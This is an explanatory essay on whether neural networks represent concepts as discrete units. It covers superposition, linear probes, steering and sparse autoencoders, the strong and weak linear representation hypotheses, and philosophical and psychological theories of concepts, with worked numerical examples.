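# Concepts as discrete units in neural network representations

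## How neural networks represent information

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Neural networks can classify images, translate languages and write text, but nobody decides in advance what their internal numbers should represent. Interpretability researchers try to work this out after training. Much of their work assumes that a trained network represents concepts ("dog", "past tense", "text in Arabic") as roughly discrete units, which researchers can count, label, switch on and combine. A concept unit is any part or pattern of the network's activity that someone proposes as representing one concept. Researchers disagree about whether networks contain such units, and following the debate requires a little geometry and some familiarity with the tools they use.

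### Activation vectors and directions

A network computes in layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and puts out another. A layer computes each output number by multiplying each input by a weight, adding up the products and a constant (the bias), and usually passing the total through an activation function. ReLU, a common activation function, leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The element that computes one output number is a neuron, and the number is its activation. The activation vector is the full list of a layer's activations for one input. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a separate activation vector for every token at every layer.

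An activation vector with two entries is a point in a plane. The same geometry applies to a vector with four thousand entries, which is a point in a four-thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, and an activation vector can have a larger or smaller component along it.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, and suppose it represents two features, where a feature is a property that a network is said to represent. "Text in Arabic" goes with the direction d₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and "legal document" with d₂ = (0.8, −0.6). Both have length one, and they are perpendicular. For a contract in Arabic, with the first feature at intensity 2 and the second at intensity 1, the activation vector is a weighted sum of the two directions:

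a = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (0.8, −0.6) = (2, 1)

The dot product of a with each feature's direction gives back that feature's intensity. It is calculated by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For d₁ this gives 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and for d₂ it gives 2 × 0.8 − 1 × 0.6 = 1. Neither feature affects the other's result, because the dot product of perpendicular directions is zero.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is a weighted sum of those directions. The features can be complicated functions of the input; only the last step, from features to activation vector, has to be linear. The linear representation hypothesis is the further claim that trained networks do represent features this way.

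Neurons are also directions, and in the example they are the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Whether the axes differ from other directions in any important way depends on the architecture. ReLU acts on each number separately, which gives features some tendency to line up with single neurons during training. The residual stream of a transformer (the running vector to which successive layers of a language model add their outputs) has no such function acting on it. Rotating that whole space and undoing the rotation in the next weights would give a model that computes exactly the same thing with different axes. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" only for layers where the architecture makes the axes special.

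### Local and distributed codes

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) describes two ways a network can assign its neurons to the things it represents. In a local representation, each entity has its own neuron. In a distributed representation, each entity corresponds to a pattern of activity over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in the patterns of many entities.

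Their example of the difference is a network that learns that chimpanzees like onions. Under a local code, learning changes the connections of the chimpanzee unit and leaves the gorilla unit unchanged. Under a distributed code, the patterns for chimpanzee and gorilla overlap, so the changed connections also alter the effects of the gorilla pattern, and the network generalises without a separate mechanism. When the items are unrelated, the same overlap is harmful and is called interference. Perpendicular patterns would eliminate both interference and this generalisation.

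The term "distributed" covers more than one arrangement. Olah's *Distributed Representations* (2023) distinguishes two of them, using an example from Thorpe's 1989 work on neural codes. In the example, four colours and four shapes make sixteen coloured shapes, and each neuron is either on or off. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one for "green square", one for "red circle" and so on. A compositional code uses eight, four for the colours and four for the shapes, and turns on two at a time. A dense code needs only four, since four on-off neurons have sixteen possible patterns. But in the dense code no single neuron stands for "green", and in general no weighted sum of the four neurons distinguishes green things from the rest.

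Olah argues that composition and dense packing draw on the same limited capacity. A group of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ possible patterns. If n features can occur in any combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. If the features never occur together, each needs only one pattern, so the neurons can represent up to 2ᵐ features. Features that combine only a little can use intermediate codes. In one such code, neurons A and B together mean "green", D and E together mean "square", and each neuron also belongs to a few other pairs.

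Someone who studied only neuron A in that last code would find it active for several colours and might be puzzled. Interpretability researchers had a similar experience with trained networks. Their early work examined individual neurons, partly in homage to the neuron doctrine, the view that single neurons are the structural and functional units of the nervous system (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Many neurons responded to seemingly unrelated things. One, for example, is active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*). Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron has a single consistent meaning across all the inputs that activate it.

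The activation of a polysemantic neuron does not show which of its several meanings applies. The activations of the other neurons may show this, which is why researchers shifted their attention from neurons to directions. In the two-number layer above, Arabic text alone, at intensity 2, sets the first number to 1.2, and a legal document alone, at intensity 1, sets it to 0.8. The first number mixes these two unrelated properties, but the directions d₁ and d₂ separate them perfectly. Mixed neurons can therefore arise even when a layer has as many dimensions as features, as long as the features lie at an angle to the axes.

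### Vehicle and content

*Zoom In* (2020), an article by Olah and other colleagues, describes a neuron in an image classifier, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The neuron responds to the eyes and whiskers of cats, to furry legs and to the shiny fronts of cars. Philosophers of cognitive science would call the neuron's activation a vehicle, the thing inside the system that does the representing, and would call cats' whiskers and car fronts its contents, the things represented. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the terrain is the content.

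*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a philosopher's introduction to the distinction between content and what carries it, recommends the distinction to interpretability researchers because they have used the word "feature" for both. *Zoom In* uses it for parts of a network, joined by weights, and elsewhere for the dog-related features that neurons detect, which are properties of dogs. If "feature" means only the content, we can ask separately what the classifier represents (dogs, say, or merely fluffy-looking things) and which neuron, pattern or direction carries that content, and at which layer. Evidence about one question does not necessarily answer the other.

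### Superposition

A layer with n dimensions has at most n mutually perpendicular directions. In superposition, the layer stores more than n features by using directions that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues proposed superposition as an explanation for polysemantic neurons, since some neurons must represent several features if there are more features than neurons.

The smallest instructive case has three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

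A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −0.5, so each active feature changes the readings of the other two. If only A is active, at intensity 1, the activation vector is (1, 0), and its dot products with the directions for A, B and C give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two readings of −0.5 are interference. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore represent three features without error when only one is active at a time.

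When A and B are both active at intensity 1, the activation vector is (0.5, 0.87). The reading for A is 0.5, because B adds −0.5 to A's own 1, and the reading for B is 0.5 for the same reason. The ReLU changes the reading for C from −1 to 0, but it doesn't correct the low readings for A and B. If B is at most half as intense as A, its reading after the ReLU is 0. If all three are equally active, they cancel, and the activation vector is the same as when none of them is active.

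| Active features | Activation vector | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 1 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A at 1, B at 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C at 1 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When two feature directions have a positive dot product, activating one feature produces a false positive reading for the other. ReLU lets this reading through, so *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive overlap as the harmful kind. For example, if five feature directions are evenly spaced in a plane, activating one feature alone gives each of its two neighbours a reading of about 0.31. A negative bias of the same size would remove these false readings but would also reduce the true one from 1 to 0.69.

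Features are less likely to interfere with each other when each is rarely active. If each of the three features is active on one input in a hundred, independently, then only about one in a hundred of the inputs with any feature active has two or more. If each is active half the time, the share is 57 per cent. Accounts of superposition therefore rely heavily on sparsity, the condition that most features are absent from most inputs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, adds that features must share limited room during training. Frequent or important features tend to get directions that overlap less with others, while rare or unimportant ones can be packed together with little loss.

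A plane also has unusually little room for nearly perpendicular directions. A space with n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but Elhage and colleagues point out that the number of almost perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. In a layer with thousands of dimensions, the overlap between any two directions can be far smaller than 0.5.

### Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders

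A linear probe tests whether one can read a concept off a network's activation vectors. The researcher collects inputs labeled, for example, "Arabic" or "not Arabic", runs them through the network and records the activation vectors at some layer. A simple classifier then learns a weight for each entry of the vector, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. These weights define a direction in the space of activation vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) proposed the method for studying what individual layers contribute.

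A probe can find only concepts for which someone has prepared labels. It also detects correlation, so, as Sharkey and colleagues stress, it may find information in a layer that nothing later in the network uses. In Olah's example of coloured shapes, the local code has one neuron for each of sixteen combinations of colour and shape. A probe for "red" would succeed on this code by giving equal weight to the four neurons for red shapes, but Olah would not say that the code has a feature for red.

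Steering intervenes where a probe only reads. The researcher picks a concept, computes a vector d for it and adds a multiple of d to the activation vector while the network is running:

new a = a + αd

A positive α should bring out the concept in the network's output and a negative one should suppress it, without changing the weights. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to calculate d, called the difference in means, which takes the average activation vector over texts that show the concept and subtracts the average over texts that do not. If the averages were (2.2, 2.6) for Arabic texts and (1, 1) for comparable texts in other languages, d would be (1.2, 1.6), which points along the Arabic direction of the earlier example. Simpler versions use a single pair of contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate" in *From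 Weights to Activations* (2026).

Both methods begin with a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) begins with the activation vectors alone. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild them from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Each entry is an atom, a name that leaves open whether the direction means anything. The dictionary has many more atoms than the layer has dimensions; Shu and colleagues cite SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, with 8 and 32 times as many. The basic version, in their account, comes to this:

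- Encoder: h = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)
- Decoder: â = W_dec h + b_dec
- Loss: ‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the entries of h)

The encoder turns the activation vector a into a long list h, with one intensity per atom. The atoms are the columns of W_dec. The decoder multiplies each atom by its intensity and adds the results to produce â, a reconstruction of a. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between a and â. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total intensity and so pushes most entries of h to zero.

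The three directions in the plane show why the penalty is necessary. The vector (0.5, 0.87) equals both A + B and 2A + 2B + C, because A, B and C sum to zero. Both combinations are exact, so reconstruction error is zero for each. The penalty favors the first because its intensities add up to 2, while those of the second add up to 5. Whether the network also made the vector this way depends on whether its features really are sparse.

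The penalty also makes the SAE underestimate intensities. If one atom with a true intensity of 1 accounts for the whole vector, the SAE minimises (1 − x)² + λx, and the best x is 1 − λ/2, slightly below the true value. Later designs try to avoid this shrinkage. A TopK SAE drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest intensities, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every intensity below a learned threshold to zero.

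Training yields numbered atoms without names. To label one, the researcher runs a large body of text through the network and collects the passages on which the atom is most active. The researcher, or often another language model, then looks for what those passages have in common. If the top passages for an atom are all in Arabic, the atom gets the label "text in Arabic". Another method is to list the output words that the atom's direction makes more likely. Sharkey and colleagues insist that both kinds of label are hypotheses until someone has tested them. One test, which *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) mentions alongside reading the top passages, is to intervene along the atom's direction and see whether the output changes as the label predicts.

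## What the claim of discrete concept units says

The strongest form of the claim is that a trained network has a fixed list of concept units, each representing one concept. When a language model processes an Arabic contract for the sale of a dog, the units for "text in Arabic", "legal document" and "dog" become active and nearly all the others stay inactive. A layer's activation vector is the sum of the active units' contributions. An Arabic poem, or an English story about a dog, would activate some of the same units. A researcher with the complete list could therefore read off everything the layer represents and remove "dog" without affecting the rest.

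Elhage and colleagues similarly start from an ideal image classifier in which each neuron responds to one visual property, such as the colour red or a dog's snout. Real networks depart from this ideal, and Elhage and colleagues suggest that a real network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one that has no interference. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) opens with Democritus, who held that the division of matter must end at indivisible units, and looks for the equivalent in language models. It calls these units atoms, using the word in a stronger sense than when it means an entry in an SAE's dictionary.

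According to the lay summary of *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models*, a good unit should account accurately for the network's internal activity and stay clear when the network processes different text. The paper reports that neurons and ordinary learned features do not fully meet both requirements, and that a new method finds better units in the Gemma and Llama families of language models. This would support part of the strong claim, but a list of units can be accurate and stable without being the only such list or covering everything the network has learned.

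### Seven separate claims

The strong claim is a bundle of seven, and each one could fail while others hold.

| Claim | What it says | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Separability | Researchers can read and change one concept's carrier without disturbing the others. | Every change that strengthens "text in Arabic" also makes the network treat the text as religious. |
| Determinate identity | There is a fact about which units a representation contains, how many there are and which concept each one matches. | A list of six units and a list of nine account equally well for everything the layer does. |
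| Simplicity | A unit has an intensity and no further inner structure. | The activation vectors for one concept form a ring, and the position on the ring affects the output. |
| Recombination | The same unit recurs as a part of different thoughts. | The network uses unrelated directions for the dog in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog". |
| Constant meaning | A unit means the same in every context. | One direction stands for coffee in recipes and for coffins in obituaries. |
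| Completeness | For every concept the network has, some unit carries it. | The network applies a concept reliably, but nothing in its activity stands for that concept. |
| Independence of method | The units exist whether or not anyone uses a particular tool to find them. | A tool finds equally convincing units in a network with random weights. |

Recombination and constant meaning are different properties, though they are easy to confuse. A unit could appear in many different thoughts and contribute something different to each, as the word "bank" does in sentences about rivers and about money. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) is named after an apparent case of this in an SAE.

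Concept units could also be independent of method without having determinate identity. Hills, for example, exist whether or not anyone surveys them, but a county may have no exact number of hills, because nothing settles whether two neighbouring summits belong to one hill or two. Conversely, concept units could have determinate identity but depend on the method. An SAE of a given size might always produce the same list of units, while SAEs of other sizes produce other lists. The count would then be definite only relative to the size the researcher chose.

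Some definitions of a concept already include several of these claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a concept as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify in different contexts. According to the survey, a reader may need the context to tell which concept is present, as with "bank", but the concept itself should remain stable from one context to the next. This definition makes recombination and constant meaning part of the content. It leaves open whether they also hold for the vehicle, since a network could represent the same stable concept along different directions in different contexts.

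### What the comparison with particles adds

Electrons can be counted (a helium atom has two), all have the same mass and charge, and keep both when they join an atom. If concept units resemble particles, they can be counted, which requires determinate identity; they are the same in every occurrence, which requires recombination and constant meaning; and they don't change when combined, which requires separability.

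Unlike discrete units, the eggs and flour in a cake change when they are baked together, and nobody can take the egg out afterwards. If a network combined concepts in this way, its representations of a guard dog and a poodle might have no part in common, even though it had learned about dogs from both.

The comparison with particles is limited because a concept unit can be active at different intensities, such as 0.3 or 2, whereas an electron is either present or not. Being able to count things also doesn't prove that they are basic constituents, since physicists count quasiparticles, which are collective patterns in a material.

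Concept units are usually said to be only *approximately* discrete, which allows for some interference between them. Two random vectors of length one in a 4,000-dimensional space typically have a dot product of about 1/√4000, or 0.016, positive or negative. If one other feature is active at intensity 1, the reading for "dog" is off by about 0.016. If a hundred others are active at that intensity, their effects partly cancel, and the typical error is √100 × 0.016, or 0.16. This error matters little if the goal is only to tell whether "dog" is present at intensity 1.

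Other departures are harder to dismiss as noise. Measuring intensities more precisely won't help if a unit's meaning changes between contexts, or if half of what a network has learned has no unit. Saying that the claim holds approximately is informative only with the size of the error and the conditions under which it stays small.

### Four things that "discrete" can mean

The word "discrete" is used for several independent properties of a representation. A unit's values can be discrete, meaning that it is only ever on or off. The list of units can be discrete, meaning that there is a finite number of distinct kinds. People also call a representation discrete when each concept has its own neuron, and sometimes merely because it is linear.

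Suppose a layer of two neurons represents the temperature in a weather report along the direction (0.6, 0.8), with one unit of intensity for every ten degrees. Ten degrees gives the activation vector (0.6, 0.8), and 25 degrees gives (1.5, 2). The representation is linear, and temperature has a single concept unit, but its values are continuous and both neurons help represent it. The toy networks of Elhage and colleagues likewise have a finite list of features with continuous values, where each feature is either zero or a number between 0 and 1.

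A network could represent whether the current word is inside quotation marks by slightly raising the activations of five hundred neurons whenever a quotation is open. This state has only two values, yet removing any one of those neurons would hardly affect how the network represents it.

An on-off state can also lack a direction. Suppose that two neurons are each on (1) or off (0), and that the network treats a text as a joke when exactly one of them is on. A linear probe multiplies the neurons' values by weights w₁ and w₂, and classifies the text as a joke when the sum exceeds a threshold c. For the probe to be right when only one neuron is on, w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than c. For it to be right when both are off, c must be at least 0. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2c, and so greater than c, which means that any linear probe that gets the other three cases right wrongly classifies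 the text as a joke when both neurons are on.

Having a neuron to itself doesn't make a representation linear either. Elhage and colleagues describe a way to pack two numbers between 0 and 1 into one:

t = (⌊Zx⌋ + y) / Z

Here Z is a whole number and ⌊Zx⌋ means Zx rounded down. With Z = 10, x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the result is 0.352. The first decimal place gives x rounded down to the nearest tenth, and the remaining digits give y. One neuron carries both quantities, but neither has its own direction. They doubt that networks use such codes widely, partly because a network would have to unpack the numbers before it could compute with them in the usual way.

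Finally, a linear representation need not contain a definite list of units. A layer could represent a town's position by two numbers, its distances east and north of some point. A dot product gives either distance, but another dot product gives the distance north-east, and nothing in the plane makes one pair of axes the true units rather than another.

The dispute about concept units is mainly about whether a network's concepts form a discrete list. Continuous intensities and polysemantic neurons are therefore not evidence against the view, but they rule out its simplest version, in which each concept has one neuron that is either on or off.

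### The weak and strong linear representation hypothesis

People often state the linear representation hypothesis as "networks represent features as directions", which could mean some features or all of them. Lewis Smith, then an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, separated the two readings in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak form, networks use directions to represent some or many of their features, and in the strong form, all or the vast majority. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form much more speculative.

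Barez and colleagues count the more recent success of linear probes, steering and SAEs as support for the weak form of the hypothesis, but they also cite substantial evidence of representations that directions do not describe well. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings.

Finding more linear features cannot by itself establish the strong form, because of how researchers find them. Suppose someone trains linear probes for 500 concepts and 300 succeed. The successes suggest that the network represents many concepts linearly. The 200 failures could be concepts that the network lacks or represents in some other way, and the probes can't distinguish these cases. The 500 concepts also aren't a fair sample of the network's features, because each one needed labels before it could be tested. We therefore can't infer that 60 per cent of the network's features are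 linear, let alone that nearly all of them are.

SAEs don't need labels, but their decoders can only add up directions. An SAE will return a list of atoms for any layer, even a layer that works like the joke detector above. Accurate reconstruction does not show that the atoms are the network's own features. Smith, crediting Leo Gao of OpenAI, notes that a wide enough SAE could learn one atom for every example in its training data. It would then reconstruct each activation vector perfectly with a single active atom without explaining anything about the network.

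A better test would check a prediction of the strong form that could turn out false. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) describes recent attempts to state the hypothesis formally and test its consequences, including the idea that a layer can store many more features than it has neurons. Such results can show that there are enough directions to represent a network's features, but they don't establish whether the network represents all its features that way.

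The strong form also needs a definition of "feature" that doesn't already mention directions. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. In the joke example, "this text is a joke" has no direction, but "neuron 1 is on" and "neuron 2 is on" each have one. A defender of the strong form could say that these two are the real features and that the network later computes "this text is a joke" from them. If defenders can always reply this way, no observation could count against the hypothesis.

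Smith separates both forms from monosemanticity, the assumption that each atom stands for a single feature that people can understand in isolation. The strong form could be true without monosemanticity if a network did everything with directions but people couldn't interpret many of them. Monosemanticity could also hold for a network's units even if some of them were not directions. If both are true, a large enough catalogue of labelled atoms would describe the whole computation. Smith doubts this conclusion mainly because explaining understanding by inner representations leads to a regress, and because some knowledge may be tacit, meaning that it shows in what a system does but no part of the system represents it.

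Smith also points out that standard practice relies on monosemanticity more than researchers tend to admit. When they rank atoms by how easily someone can label them from their top passages, they assume that a good atom has a meaning visible in the text.

### Definitions of "feature"

An early attempt by Elhage and colleagues to define "feature" already contained much of the strong view. They considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat", "car" and "cat plus car" equally good features, although the last looks like a mixture of the other two. The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything unfamiliar that a network discovers, such as a chemical structure that helps AlphaFold predict the shapes of proteins. They therefore wrote their paper with the third in mind, which defines a feature as a property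 of the input that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network.

"Toy Models of Superposition" offers this definition tentatively and calls it slightly circular. The definition works well for curve detectors, which appear in many vision models above a certain size. It is less helpful for features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which the paper says is the much more common case. Even an arbitrarily large network may keep many of its features in superposition. The definition requires only that any given feature would get its own neuron in some large enough network.

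Smith objects that this definition makes sense only if there is already a definite set of "properties of the input", and if a large network would devote one unit to each. The definition thus assumes much of determinate identity and completeness before anyone has examined a network. The toy experiments also start from a definite list of features, which Elhage and colleagues wrote and used to generate the inputs, so there was a correct list for the network to recover. The experiments show that a small network can store such a list in superposition, but they can't show that a language model trained on ordinary text has one. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

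The strong view was also attractive for a practical reason. If researchers could list every feature in a model, they might be able to show that certain harmful mechanisms were absent. A partial list could still reveal that a mechanism is present, but only a complete one could show that it is absent. Smith suspects that few researchers would defend the strong view if someone stated it explicitly, though plans to rule out harmful mechanisms in this way depend on it.

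Papers still define "feature" differently. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and components of circuits (connected parts of a network that together produce some behaviour), and attributes this to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) defines them as human-interpretable properties that activations encode, so the word refers to what is represented rather than to the part of the network that represents it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* uses the word for a unit in an SAE. Barez and colleagues prefer to define a feature as any geometric structure in activation space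 that predicts a concept and has a causal effect on its expression, which allows features to be curves.

These differences affect what a claim about features means. Smith mentions an SAE from Anthropic with 34 million dimensions. "The model has 34 million features" is nearly trivial if features are SAE units, because the researchers chose the number. If features are the properties the model represents, it is a bold claim about the model.

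Many researchers would say that features are really computational primitives, the basic variables of the algorithm that the network runs. Elhage and colleagues compare finding features to dividing a computer program's memory into variables. This definition has the advantage of not mentioning human understanding, and it makes the units something to discover. Its difficulty is that several algorithms can compute the same thing with different variables. To multiply 3 by 5, a network could add three fives. It could also use the identity

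xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and compute 16 − 1 = 15. In the second algorithm the sum and the difference of the two numbers are variables, and in the first they never appear. The output alone does not reveal which algorithm the network uses.

To investigate further, a researcher can look for a part of the network that tracks x + y, change it, and see whether the answer changes as predicted. But *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether such work must end in one true decomposition of the network. Biologists explain the same organism through organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The paper proposes judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for a given purpose. On this view, it may not be an anomaly when a larger SAE splits one atom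 into several more specific ones.

Their argument threatens determinate identity more than it threatens the other claims. Some decompositions can still be ruled out. If changing the supposed x + y variable has no effect on the answer, the second algorithm is the wrong description. Choosing is harder when two descriptions pass all the same tests. In Smith's example with three colours and three shapes, one SAE might learn six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, while a larger one learns nine, one for each combination of colour and shape. Both could reconstruct the layer well.

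### Four hard cases

Smith asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have a unit for each. Suppose the network represents a greyhound as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length one, for "dog" and for what distinguishes greyhounds from other dogs. An SAE could use both directions at intensity 1, for a total of 2. It could also learn a single "greyhound" atom that points midway between them and use it at intensity √2, or about 1.41. The sparsity penalty is lower for the single atom, so the "dog" atom may stay inactive for greyhounds. Barez and colleagues call this absorption. The SAE's list of concepts would then differ from the network's, even though the network had a definite list.

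A fair test of separability uses logically unrelated concepts, such as "text in Arabic" and "legal document". Every greyhound is a dog, so a network that lost "dog" but kept "greyhound" intact would be making a mistake. When changing one of these two concepts disturbs the other, the cause may be the relation between them rather than a defect in the units that carry them.

A network might have separate units for red and yellow and represent orange as a mixture. Or it might arrange hues around a continuous circle, and people call one stretch of it "red". Simplicity would then fail, because a hue has a position as well as an intensity, and there would be no definite number of colour units. Red also raises a problem for constant meaning, since red hair and red wine are different colours. The same unit could be active for both while the shade it indicates depends on the noun.

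A program that repeats a step usually keeps a loop counter, a variable that records how many repetitions it has done. Smith argues that a network could have such a variable within its own computation. The counter could have its own direction, a simple intensity and a large effect on the output, and so satisfy separability and simplicity, but it would match nothing in the input. If it reached 3 while the network processed a tax form, a poem and a piece of code, someone reading the top passages would find nothing in common among them and might discard the atom as meaningless.

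This would violate monosemanticity but not the strong linear representation hypothesis. Whether the counter is a concept depends on the definition. Barez and colleagues allow concepts with no natural human description, but defining features as properties of the input excludes the counter. Smith presents the counter as plausible but hypothetical.

A network could place the days of the week evenly around a circle, about 51 degrees (360/7) apart, even though having exactly seven days makes them look like the easiest case for discrete units. It could then work out what comes two days after Tuesday by rotating Tuesday's vector about 103 degrees. A linear probe could still detect Tuesday with a threshold of 0.8, because the dot product with Tuesday's direction is 1 for Tuesday's vector and about 0.62 for Monday's and Wednesday's.

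Changing the day is less straightforward. In the earlier example of the Arabic contract, adding the direction for "legal document" left "text in Arabic" unchanged. But adding Wednesday's direction to Tuesday's vector at equal strength produces a vector pointing halfway between the two days, which corresponds to no day. The network would have a finite list of seven contents, each readable with a linear probe, but all seven would share one carrier.

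## What philosophers and psychologists mean by a concept

Whether a network contains concept units depends partly on what a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) gives three main answers: a concept may be a mental representation, an ability or an abstract meaning.

Most cognitive scientists take concepts to be mental representations. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy, her mind contains a structured representation with parts for Dave, Cathy and being taller, and those parts are her concepts. She can rearrange them to think that Cathy is taller than Dave. This helps explain how a finite mind can have an unlimited number of different thoughts.

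Michael Dummett and other philosophers influenced by Ludwig Wittgenstein treat concepts as abilities. Someone who has the concept "cat" can tell cats from other things and draw some inferences about them. Dummett argued that an inner symbol for "cat" would explain nothing by itself, because we would then have to explain how the thinker understands the symbol. His opponents reply that abilities need explaining too, and that the best explanation will probably mention representations.

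Christopher Peacocke holds that concepts are meanings, which exist whether or not anyone thinks them. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, but someone can learn something from the sentence "Orwell is Blair" and not from "Orwell is Orwell", so the names express different concepts. Critics ask how a mind could grasp an abstract object that has no causes or effects.

Asking where a concept is located is straightforward only if concepts are mental representations. A representation is a state of some system, so each occurrence of it has a location. If concepts are abilities, a researcher can locate the machinery behind them but not the abilities themselves, just as an anatomist can find the muscles a swimmer uses but not the ability to swim. If concepts are meanings, they are no more inside a network than the number seven is. A researcher who looks for "dog" in a layer is looking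 for a vehicle, the state that carries a meaning, whereas Peacocke's concepts are contents, the meanings themselves. He could therefore deny that any layer contains the concept "dog" and still accept that a certain direction represents dogs.

People who agree that concepts are mental representations still disagree about what, if anything, they have inside them.

### Definitions

On the classical theory, most concepts consist of simpler concepts that define them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Classical Theory of Concepts* describes a definition as a set of conditions that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient, so the concept covers exactly the things that meet all of them. "Bachelor" would consist of "unmarried" and "man". If "bird" consisted of "animal", "feathered" and "beaked", a penguin would be just as much a bird as a robin is.

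The theory's main attraction is that it explains categorization, learning and reference with the same few parts. Margolis and Laurence illustrate this with "bird". To decide whether something is a bird, a person breaks the concept into its parts and checks whether each one applies. To learn the concept, the person reverses this process, assembling the parts from experience. The parts also determine which things the word "bird" refers to.

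Hardly anyone has found a definition that others accept. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and there is still no agreed replacement. Wittgenstein used the example of games. Chess, patience and bouncing a ball against a wall seem to have no property in common that makes them all games. Instead they have overlapping similarities, as members of a family may share a nose, a build or a way of walking, and Wittgenstein called this family resemblance. Vague concepts such as "bald" and "short" are also a problem for the theory that concepts are definitions, as The Encyclopedia of the Mind notes. Nor does the theory explain why people consider apples more typical fruit than plums and classify them faster.

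### Prototypes and exemplars

Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis built a different theory, the prototype theory, around typicality. People can reliably rate how well a member of a category fits their idea of it, and Rosch and Mervis pointed out that these ratings predict performance in many other tasks. In this theory, something is a bird if it has enough of the attributes in the concept, and no single attribute is essential.

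Tversky and Hemenway's *Objects, Parts, and Categories* lists five attributes that tend to occur together: having a beak, having wings, flying, eating worms and building nests. A robin has all five. An emperor penguin and a bat each have two, since the penguin has a beak and wings, and the bat has wings and flies. Under the theory, some attributes can have more weight than others, which separates the penguin from the bat. If the beak counts for 3 and the others for 1 each, the robin scores 7, the penguin 4 and the bat 2, so a threshold of 3.5 correctly classifies the robin and the penguin as birds and excludes the bat. Similarly, if "game" has six attributes and a threshold of three, two activities can both be games without sharing an attribute.

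Linear probes also use weights and a threshold, but the researcher chose that form, so a successful probe for "bird" is not evidence that the network uses prototypes. Stronger responses to robins than to penguins would not be enough either, because the network might have seen more robins in training. Rosch herself warned, in *Principles of Categorization* (1978), that her principles were not a model of how adults mentally process categories.

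Prototypes explain quick judgments better than considered ones. Even children say that a dog is still a dog after surgeons have made it look like a raccoon. Prototypes also combine badly. People expect a pet fish to be brightly coloured, although neither the typical pet nor the typical fish is, and "chairs that were purchased on a Wednesday" has no prototype. If a network represented "pet fish" by adding a prototype for "pet" to one for "fish", neither prototype would supply the bright colour.

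A prototype is a summary of a category. On the rival exemplar theory, which Noba's *Categories and Concepts* contrasts with it, people remember individual examples and compare new things with them. Atypical members are the best argument for this view. Suppose each animal is a point on a scale, with two remembered robins at 0, a remembered penguin at 4 and three remembered bats at 6. A new penguin at 4 is 2.67 away from the average bird but only 2 away from the average bat, so comparison with averages classifies it as a bat. A common exemplar rule counts the similarity between two animals as e^(−distance) and adds up the similarities:

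- Birds: 1 + 0.018 + 0.018 = 1.04
- Bats: 0.135 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 0.41

The new penguin counts as a bird because it closely resembles one remembered bird. Likewise, someone could recognise a new card game as a game because it resembles patience, without any idea of what games in general are like.

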